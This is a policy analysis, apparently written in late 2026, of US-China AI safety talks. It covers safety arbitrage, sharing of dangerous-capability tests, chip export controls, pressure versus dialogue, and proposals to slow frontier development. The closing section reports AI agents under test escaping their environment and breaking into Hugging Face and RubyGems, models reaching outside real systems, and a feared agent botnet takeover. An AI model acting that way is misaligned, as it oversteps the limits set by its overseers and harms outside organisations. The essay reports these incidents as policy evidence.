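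Others put more weight on the contact itself. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), wrote just before the September summit that earlier talks had produced little except frustration, but that new ones could help make more serious coordination possible. Welch cited incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot went beyond the limits of their tests. Those incidents are a reason to talk, but the models misbehaved on their own, and no criminal group was using them.

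In *Before the first AI crisis*, written just after the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for a "habit of talking". They work with the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. An official can more easily judge an alarming message from the other capital if they already know the sender from working together. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes what such a habit might involve: agreeing on definitions, exchanging information routinely, and setting procedures for reporting incidents and reviewing them afterwards.

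Even people who oppose AI regulation can support talks of this kind. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, backs discussion of shared concerns and channels for crises, as long as the United States accepts no enforceable limits on its companies. Such broad support helps the narrow agenda politically, though it exists partly because the talks would require very little of anyone.

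### A common threat

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in what each country had written for its own audience. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They left out international declarations, which governments often tailor to other governments. Bilingual researchers read the texts line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they addressed. Two of them then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic, and the team resolved differences between their grades by discussion.

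They found strong agreement on only two risks: unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. The countries also agreed strongly that AI can improve safety and that governments should consult companies and experts. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and outside audits, and weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as computing power. The two countries therefore agreed most on ordinary product safety and less on the subjects Bessent later raised.

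The two countries were fairly close on chemical and biological weapons, but they approached the danger differently. US documents described the risk in terms of how much more a model would help someone than the internet alone. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then removed the reference in a later draft.

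Both sides also wanted to stop the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommended that the official dialogue cover tests for dangerous capabilities and include a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They published the recommendation about a year before Bessent announced the same aim.

Policy in both countries has since changed. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from government documents, and many of those came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. China's safety framework of September 2025 covers misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, so the Chinese position on those subjects is probably closer to the American one than the 2024 documents suggest. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), which draws on Edelman's seven years in unofficial (Track 2) talks, also discusses worries common to both sides about AI-enabled cyber and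 biological risks.

Non-state actors with capable models are a danger to both countries in general, but a particular group might threaten mainly one of them. A gang that attacks only American hospitals is not much of a threat to China, and the Chinese government would not be obliged to help catch it just because both countries fear terrorists with biological weapons.

### Why neither country can act alone

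Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for attackers seeking out whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. Safety arbitrage matters more as the gap between the two countries' models closes. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in early October 2026, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Overall scores are only a rough guide to skill at hacking or biology, but the trend suggests that American safeguards alone will protect Americans less and less.

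This is the strongest of the four premises, but it causes a problem for the most modest proposals. To prevent safety arbitrage, both countries' safeguards must meet a similar minimum standard. Chan's guidelines would be a step towards that standard. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides should only compare methods, without aiming even for "shared norms". If one government compared methods but left weak safeguards in place, attackers could still use its country's models.

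Open-weight models make a minimum standard harder to maintain. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts discuss how to make these models safer, but they oppose pressing China to publish fewer of them. They reason that the Chinese government would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and that the Trump administration encourages open-weight models too. Their approach may keep China in the talks, but it leaves the talks with little influence over the easiest way for criminals to get a capable model.

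### Leaving chips aside

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan (2026), a colleague of Singer's at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, and would have US officials walk away if such a deal is all China wants. Sheehan argues that safety work takes sustained effort, so a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. This is convincing for testing, where a laboratory can make a token effort, but less so for a step that outsiders can see, such as withholding a model's weights, which would help whatever the motive.

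Some analysts doubt that safety talks can be separated from chip export controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, who argues that publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit methods and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further and thinks the United States should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact.

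The Geneva meeting offers some evidence for keeping talks narrow. Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, blames its failure partly on the fact that American technical experts were meeting Chinese foreign policy officials. But four Chinese technical agencies also took part, so different delegations might not have changed much. The Chinese government wanted relief from the chip controls and could use the meeting to ask for it.

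In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI, so a dispute over chips does not always stop leaders from talking. But the summit does not show whether Chinese specialists would describe their safety tests to a government that had just restricted their computing power.

Leaving chips out of the talks also favours the United States, which wants to keep its export controls. China would also benefit, because American officials would stop using the talks to press it over surveillance or open-weight models. Each government would have to decide whether a technical exchange is worth giving up the chance to raise its main complaint.

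### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the fourth premise. It considers four risks of rivals working together on safety: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. The paper assesses how serious each risk would be in four areas of research.

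| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
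| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are safest because they mostly record what both sides already know, though governments have sometimes used international standards to favour their own companies. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The two sides can agree in advance on what to check, which limits what either learns. But an inspector in a data centre might notice its security systems, and a rival that helped build the checking tools could hide a flaw in them and later use it to cheat.

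Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train other models. Evaluations are risky mainly because good tests contain expert knowledge about weapons or hacking, and because testers have to find ways to bring out a model's full capabilities.

Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols and verification to be the more suitable areas, but add that governments need not avoid the other two. Their ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurements. They also did not rate the benefits, so an exchange can be rated safe simply because neither side learns anything from it.

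One of their example protocols directly concerns non-state actors. The two countries could develop general standards for protecting model weights from theft while each company kept its own defences secret. Both sides' documents already stress theft, so this may be a better first topic than testing, despite the fear of spying.

The two 2025 papers and the think-tank proposals are less independent of each other than they look. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, Singer co-wrote the second, and MacCarthy and Schonander build on Singer's and Sheehan's ideas. Support from outside this group therefore counts for more. One example is a Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US Launch AI Dialogue*, who also prefers narrow topics to a sweeping framework.

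### An example: testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose the exchange on testing that Bessent expects began with whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The testers first have to decide what help would be dangerous to give, and to which users. They write questions or laboratory tasks, find the prompts that bring out the model's full ability, and compare people who use the model with people who don't. Finally, someone has to decide what result should delay a release.

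The two governments could share the design of the comparison at little risk. For example, few people finished the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in Massachusetts, so a Chinese institute planning a similar one could recruit more participants or set easier tasks.

Officials could also discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, and how to set a threshold for delaying a release. Bucknall and colleagues think that general software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, can be shared without the dangers of sharing the tests themselves.

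Singer would withhold the ways testers prompt models to disclose sensitive data and any specialist knowledge, such as biology, that developers feed into the models. By the same reasoning, each side should keep private its most sensitive test questions and the model's answers. Terrorists would most like to have this same material, so both governments have a reason to protect it apart from their rivalry.

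China would gain from American experience, because its research on the safety of frontier models is newer and a test for forbidden content could miss a model that helps a novice through the practical work. The United States would gain if a Chinese developer found a dangerous ability in a model before releasing it for anyone to download. It might also learn from Chinese tests. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's.

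Critics object that test methods reveal capabilities, which is true of some parts of a test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction is useful in testing, but it also made models much better at many tasks, and developers later built it into some models. Questions written by experts could reveal which steps in making a weapon they consider hard. A reliable score could also help a weapons programme's staff tell whether their model was improving.

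Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability is sometimes hard to separate from building it. As a guide, Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Nobody can calculate such percentages in advance, so officials would have to judge each item with help from the companies that know the models. Where they were unsure, they could keep to general approaches. Secure computing environments might eventually let one country test the other's model without revealing its test questions, but Bucknall and colleagues describe only early demonstrations.

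### What talks add

The other common objection is that a narrow agenda produces only what each government would have done anyway. Sheehan largely accepts this. In what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the most important decisions are domestic. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise describe the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a policy that each side already favoured for its own reasons. On that account, the statement made both governments' policies public without changing them.

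Sheehan believes talks would still improve each side's methods. But researchers already publish a great deal. The Massachusetts trial is public, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese company had cited American model evaluations in a document from 2024 or earlier. Official talks are most useful for unpublished work, but much of that, such as the classified US test of hacking ability, is secret for good reason.

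Some useful material falls between the two. For example, testers rarely publish their failed attempts, and companies see patterns of misuse that they don't fully report. Chan's proposal to share those patterns is therefore one of the most promising, and it deals directly with criminals and terrorists. Sharing them has risks, since a prompt that got past one company's safeguards might work on another's, but officials could describe the method and the suspected aim without sharing the exact prompt.

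The other benefit Sheehan sees is knowledge of what the rival is doing. Without it, leaders on each side will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win. An American official can't just take a Chinese counterpart's word that they take a risk seriously, but a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether the counterpart understands it. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also value the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those comments too, and may become more guarded. The knowledge also won't always be calming, because an American delegation that found little Chinese testing would return with a new argument for racing ahead.

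Sheehan admits that parallel efforts may not be enough as the technology advances. Bessent also seems to regard the current agenda as a beginning, and said in November that the two countries would need to take up "new areas of risk management", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the October event, Chan and Sheehan had named two modest aims for the November exchange: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border AI incidents. Chan thought both were feasible, and the two governments had already agreed to them on paper in September.

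## The case for pressure, alongside talks or instead of them

Many people in Washington doubt that a shared fear of criminals will get much out of the Chinese government, and they want the United States to apply pressure as well. They tend to conflate three arguments. The first is that China talks about AI only because the United States is ahead, so the United States has to keep its lead. The second is that the United States should punish China for refusing to cooperate, with tighter chip controls, sanctions or penalties for copying American models. The third and most sceptical is that talks are useless or harmful, because China would use them to stall, learn American methods or get the chip controls eased.

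These arguments lead to different policies. Bessent bases his argument on the American lead, yet he also runs the talks. A senator who expects China to steal secrets might not hold talks at all. The arguments can also conflict. If the United States will never sell China its best chips because it wants to stay ahead, it can't offer them in return for anything.

### Talking from a lead

In the May interview in which he announced the talks, Bessent said it was "of the utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead in AI (CNBC, 2026). He was blunter at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June, where he ranked the risk of China getting ahead above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026). The Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", he said, "so we have to stay ahead".

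Bessent is in a good position to judge Chinese motives, since he helps lead US policy on AI and manages the economic relationship with China. But the only evidence he offered was that the Chinese were talking, and they could have other reasons for doing so. If they want to learn from the leader, they will lose interest as they catch up. If they worry about what a model like Mythos could do to Chinese banks, they have a reason to talk regardless of who is ahead.

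The events of 2026 don't fit Bessent's explanation very well. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the American lead on benchmarks shrank sharply between May and early October. Over the same period, China went from agreeing to hold a dialogue to publishing an agreed text on a standing dialogue and an incident channel. If the American lead was why China agreed to talk, a shrinking lead should have made it less willing. But benchmark scores may not measure the part of the lead that Chinese officials care about, such as skill at hacking or the supply of chips.

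Some supporters of tighter controls also want a lead because it would allow more time for safety work. In a May policy memo reported by Domino Theory, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and will spend less time making them safe. Both governments might also put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks a larger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them.

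Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from controls that slow them down. Its argument also assumes that a leader will spend the extra time on safety. But Trump has resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In May he said that guardrails were "a little hard" to agree on while the two countries were competing. If he is right, the rivalry that Bessent credits with bringing China to the talks also makes both sides reluctant to accept limits.

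### How chip controls work as leverage

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of them. Most of these are made in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over them because they depend on American technology. Sending one to China requires a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau decides case by case for some chips and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, meaning it almost always refuses. The government can ease or tighten the controls by moving chips between these two groups.

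A government can use such controls to deny a rival something or to bargain with it. Their value in bargaining depends on the difference between how China fares if it cooperates and how it fares if it refuses. Suppose the United States wants Chinese developers to test their models before publishing them. The controls give China a reason to agree only if agreeing would get it more chips or refusing would lose it some it now gets. Very strict controls can therefore give very little leverage if nobody expects them to change.

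Most American supporters of pressure seem to want to deny China advanced chips. McGuire would combine a narrow safety dialogue with controls that widen the American lead "as much as possible", so cooperating would not get China more chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in November that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

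The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, talks more about leverage but gives much the same advice. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, urged Trump before the September summit to preserve American leverage and to judge the meeting by what China did afterwards. Harding also wanted Trump to reject any deal that sent China more of the most advanced chips or weakened the controls on chip-making equipment. If the United States follows this advice, it can use its leverage on chips only by threatening to tighten the controls further.

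The United States could make other threats. Harding wants any new trade arrangement to leave it free to impose sanctions and investment restrictions. ABC News reported that the US government has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American AI systems. The government could threaten to punish the companies responsible, but such a threat only works as leverage if the United States would hold back when China cooperated. A government that thinks copying is theft will probably want to punish it anyway.

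Sebastian Mallaby is one of the few who would bargain with the chip controls, and he would consider easing them in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so he sees no reason to treat them as non-negotiable. This is a fair point against people who expected the controls to keep China out of the field, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because Chinese models might have been even better with more chips.

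The two governments have already traded concessions on export controls, though over minerals and not AI safety. In the autumn of 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, while China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Both then suspended these measures for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended, and the Chinese one was due to expire a day later. China will evidently bargain over export controls when it has something to bargain with, but it was also able to put enough pressure on the United States to make it give something up.

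Chip controls could also help keep capable models from criminals without an agreement with China. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, the open-weight models they publish for anyone to download may be weaker. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the controls do nothing about models that are already public. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China's, and criminals could download those too.

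### What the United States eased and tightened in 2026

On 15 January the Commerce Department relaxed its export policy for buyers in China, moving Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set ceilings on a chip's computing performance and on how fast it can move data to and from its memory. Nvidia's newest designs remained under the stricter policy.

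The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers to keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely. These conditions protect American supply and guard against military use. They do not require the buyer to test its AI models for dangerous abilities or depend on anything the Chinese government does about AI safety, so if the chips were a bargaining tool, the United States did not use them to ask for safety measures.

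It isn't clear how much China wanted the H200 anyway. On the day of Bessent's May interview, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip but none had received any. Nvidia was still seeking the Chinese government's approval to sell it (Harding 2026, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*). The Chinese government may have been holding out for better chips, or protecting its own chipmakers from competition. In either case, a threat to take the H200 away would not have worried it much.

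When CNBC asked Bessent about the clearances, he said the report was "news to me" and called the matter "a Commerce Department function". Later in the same interview, he said the United States would set up an AI protocol with China. If the US government were using chip licences to win concessions in those talks, it would presumably have kept Bessent, its negotiator, informed.

The main tightening of US export controls came on 16 November. Chinese companies had been using chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres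 that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts to users.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. The department formally repealed a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports worldwide, but this changed little because the department had never enforced that rule.

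The department said both the January relaxation and the November tightening were needed to protect American security and technology. In January it said it wanted to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. In November it warned that models trained on rented chips could support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Nearly everyone in the administration agrees that the United States should stay ahead, but this doesn't settle which chips it should sell. A common argument for selling older chips is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

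The November rule gives the United States a better tool for bargaining. Officials review applications from overseas data centres case by case, so they could approve more of them if China became more cooperative and fewer if it did not. The department has not announced any plan to do this.

### Keeping chips out of the September talks

When Bessent proposed the incident channel in New York in September, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that these controls are what the Chinese government has most consistently wanted to reopen.

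Greer gave the reason on 25 September, the day after Trump and Xi met at the White House. He told CNBC that the best chips were "the crown jewels of American technology" and how the United States stayed ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). Greer was speaking about the trade negotiations, but Bessent and He Lifeng were handling trade and AI in the same set of meetings, so the exclusion covered both.

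The United States kept chips out of the talks, which protected its lead and made it harder for China to turn a safety meeting into a chip negotiation. It also gave up the chance to offer chips in return for safety measures, which Mallaby would like to try. McGuire warned in May that China would use the American wish for talks to extract concessions that would help it close the gap. In September, China accepted the dialogue and the incident channel without getting any relief on chips, at least in public.

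This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the fear that China will only talk about AI in return for chips. The September text commits China to very little, and Chinese officials may still hope for relief later. China may also have agreed to the AI passage partly to keep the trade talks going well, since it was getting other things it wanted from them. That week, Bessent and He agreed to extend a tariff truce until 10 January 2027, and the two governments were discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side.

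The US government had not announced a new penalty to bring China to an agreement either. The existing controls remained in force, and supporters of pressure can argue that these persuaded China to cooperate. But for that to be true, the Chinese government would have had to expect some benefit on chips in return, and Greer had just ruled that out.

### The rule before Shenzhen

The November rule was the closest thing to a test of how pressure affects the talks. The US government issued it on the day Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day.

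The timing may have been deliberate. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that Trump often threatens or takes punitive action on technology before meeting Xi. The Commerce Department announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The Treasury was also running the AI talks with China. In May Bessent had treated chip licences as another department's responsibility, but six months later his staff were helping to write the rules.

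Another explanation has little to do with China's conduct in the talks. The Straits Times described a Commerce Department scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under pressure to strengthen the controls. The administration was also divided over chip sales, and Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The government had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. On this account, the rule was a response to a scandal at home and came out just before a summit by coincidence.

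The Commerce Department's statement fits either account. Bessent may have gained control of the chip rules and been using them in his diplomacy, or Commerce may have wanted everyone to know who was responsible for a measure that would anger exporters.

China called the rule "economic coercion" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026) and promised "necessary measures" in response (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). But Xi did not cancel the meeting or refuse to discuss AI. The leaders agreed to continue the trade truce, and Trump spoke afterward of "minimum guardrails". They made no breakthrough on chip controls or rare earths, according to BigGo Finance.

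This counts against the view that new restrictions will drive China away, but not against Paul Triolo's narrower warning, which was about technical talks rather than conversations between leaders. The harm he predicts would appear later, if Chinese specialists were told to say less or the two sides took longer to set up the incident channel.

The summit is even weaker evidence that pressure works. Neither government published any new Chinese commitment on AI that could be traced to the rule. The rule had also barely begun to hurt anyone, since data centres already serving Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Both leaders had strong reasons to meet regardless of the rule, including the tariff truce and Xi's role as host of the APEC summit. Nobody knows whether they would have agreed on more or on less without it.

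In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress while working with China to slow AI development worldwide. The Chinese Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in reply, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook". Less than two weeks later China agreed to the standing dialogue. Chinese officials seem able to condemn American pressure and negotiate in the same month, though this is weak evidence because Amodei doesn't speak for the US government.

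### Whether the leverage will last

Chip controls give the US leverage only while China needs American chips, and China is trying to stop needing them. Critics argue that each new restriction weakens that leverage by giving Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic chipmakers and the state another reason to subsidise them.

The H200 sales lend this argument some support, because the Chinese government was in no hurry to approve them. So does a sale of Boeing planes agreed at the Beijing summit, which in July was reportedly "falling apart" because China feared becoming dependent on American support that the United States could later cut off. Harding cites the report as evidence of how little the two countries trust each other. The episode is also an example of what critics of export controls predict, that a buyer who expects to be cut off will look elsewhere.

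Harding also quotes a forecast by other analysts that the United States has only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. They expect a "tidal wave" of cheap Chinese computing to reach world markets after that. The forecast could easily be wrong, since it depends on how fast Chinese factories learn to mass-produce advanced chips. If it is roughly right, American leverage will be mostly gone by 2029.

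People who accept this forecast can still disagree about what to do. Heritage sees it as a reason to deny chips now, because sales would help China narrow the gap sooner than it could with its own chips. Someone who favours bargaining, as Mallaby does, could answer that the US should trade access to its chips for concessions while China still wants them. Which side is right depends partly on whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking or only give China another reason to do what it would have done anyway. China's chip programme is much older than the controls on AI chips, so they can't be the whole cause, but they may have added considerable money and urgency.

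It also depends on what the United States would get in return. A few more years of lead would be a lot to give up for another promise to exchange views. Selling some older chips might be reasonable if China committed to testing its strongest models before publishing their weights, and if the United States could check that China was keeping that commitment. Harding doubts that it could, and advises officials to be sceptical that guardrails that can't be verified or enforced will constrain China.

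### Objections to talking at all

Some American politicians would rather not have the talks. In May, just after the Beijing summit, Semafor reported the views of three senators, which did not divide neatly by party. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he did not see a path to cooperation "right now" and was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. He thought the talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was not opposed but wanted more details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration and thought the two leading AI countries should discuss what limits AI should have.

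Blumenthal's worry about theft is reasonable, given the record of Chinese hacking, but officials can discuss safety without handing over a model or its code. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, and nothing in the September text would oblige an American company to grant such access. The more realistic danger is that Chinese officials will learn test methods that also help developers improve their models. American officials can limit this risk by choosing carefully what to present, but they can't remove it, because even their questions will show what worries them.

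Sceptics also fear that China will use the talks to stall. Stalling is only harmful if the United States holds something back while it waits, and in November it went ahead with new chip controls while the dialogue was under way. The trade truce may give it a stronger reason to hold back. As part of that truce, American officials put off restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies. They could also delay measures against AI companies if they feared losing soybean sales or supplies of rare earths. Since the same people handle trade and AI, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the truce or the AI talks had caused a delay.

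Trump has a different objection: an agreement could restrict American companies. In late September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt them, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On the morning of the White House summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His account of China's position is doubtful, since Xi urged AI safeguards at that meeting, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

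The White House announced the standing dialogue the next day. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's officials had been discussing guardrails with China while he rejected them in public. These positions are compatible if the talks are limited to exchanging information and warnings, which is roughly what the September text provides for, but they would conflict if the dialogue produced a proposal that American companies had to follow. Trump's objection limits the talks more than Blumenthal's does, because it would apply even if China could be trusted completely.

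Former officials answer the sceptics with an argument that doesn't depend on trusting China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that the talks were a matter of American "self-preservation". She said talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI and helps it learn about China's successes and failures, according to Chow. A government that refuses to talk loses the chance to understand the other side's vulnerabilities, or to exploit them.

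This is a good answer to people who think talks are useless, and it is hard to dismiss as naive because it comes from someone who used to work on export controls. It is a weaker answer to Blumenthal, because Chinese officials can collect information too. The United States has more to lose on technical methods, where it is generally ahead, but it may have more to gain on policy. American researchers can download and examine China's open-weight models, but they can't see from outside which Chinese agency would act on an alarming test result or how quickly it would tell the leadership. Chinese officials can already learn a great deal about how Washington makes such decisions from congressional hearings and the American press.

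Chu's argument also implies a low standard for success, since even an evasive answer can tell a skilled official something. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, set a similarly modest aim before the September summit. She thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give their officials political room to work. *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is just as guarded, and the rest of its title is advice not to count the two leaders out either.

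## The case for a wider agenda that includes loss of control and the pace of development

By aiming to keep capable models from non-state actors, Bessent treats criminals and terrorists as the main danger. Some scientists and company leaders worry more about the developers who build frontier models and the armed forces that use them. They want governments to deal with loss of control too, and some want limits on how fast companies make models more capable.

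### Danger from the developers themselves

The best evidence for this view comes from the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Keeping models from criminals would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

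Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also says that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for developers to understand and control. His timetable is a personal judgment, and he runs a competitor of OpenAI. The July attack is well documented, though he acknowledges that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

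There is less public evidence about armed forces. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that, according to an American professor of information technology, a Russian drone apparently using AI had chosen a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians in August. The case involves neither American nor Chinese forces. The two governments' statements on human control, made in Lima and reportedly in Shenzhen, cover who makes military decisions but not how quickly their forces adopt AI.

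### Why one country might not slow down alone

Competition shortens testing, as Anthropic argued in its May policy memo, and governments face the same pressure on a larger scale. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Chinese officials presumably have the same worry about American companies. If neither country will slow down alone, only an agreement that slows both can keep the more cautious one from falling behind.

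josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a long explainer for the general public, uses game theory to make this case. In the simplest version, each government can either race or slow down, and what kind of agreement they need depends on what each wants most.

Suppose each government prefers to race no matter what the other does, because it values a lead more than the added safety. Both will then race, even if they would both be better off slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties.

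If each government would rather slow down provided the other does too, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and each mainly needs good evidence that the other is slowing down. Someone who believes that losing control of AI would be a disaster for everyone will see the situation this way, because the winner of the race would suffer too. Trump, who was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" in September, probably won't. Talks that convinced both governments the danger was real could therefore change their incentives before either signed a limit.

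The claim that nobody will slow down alone is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei thinks greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two, and no leading company has offered to wait that long by itself. Both companies also released new models within about a week of their first calls to slow down.

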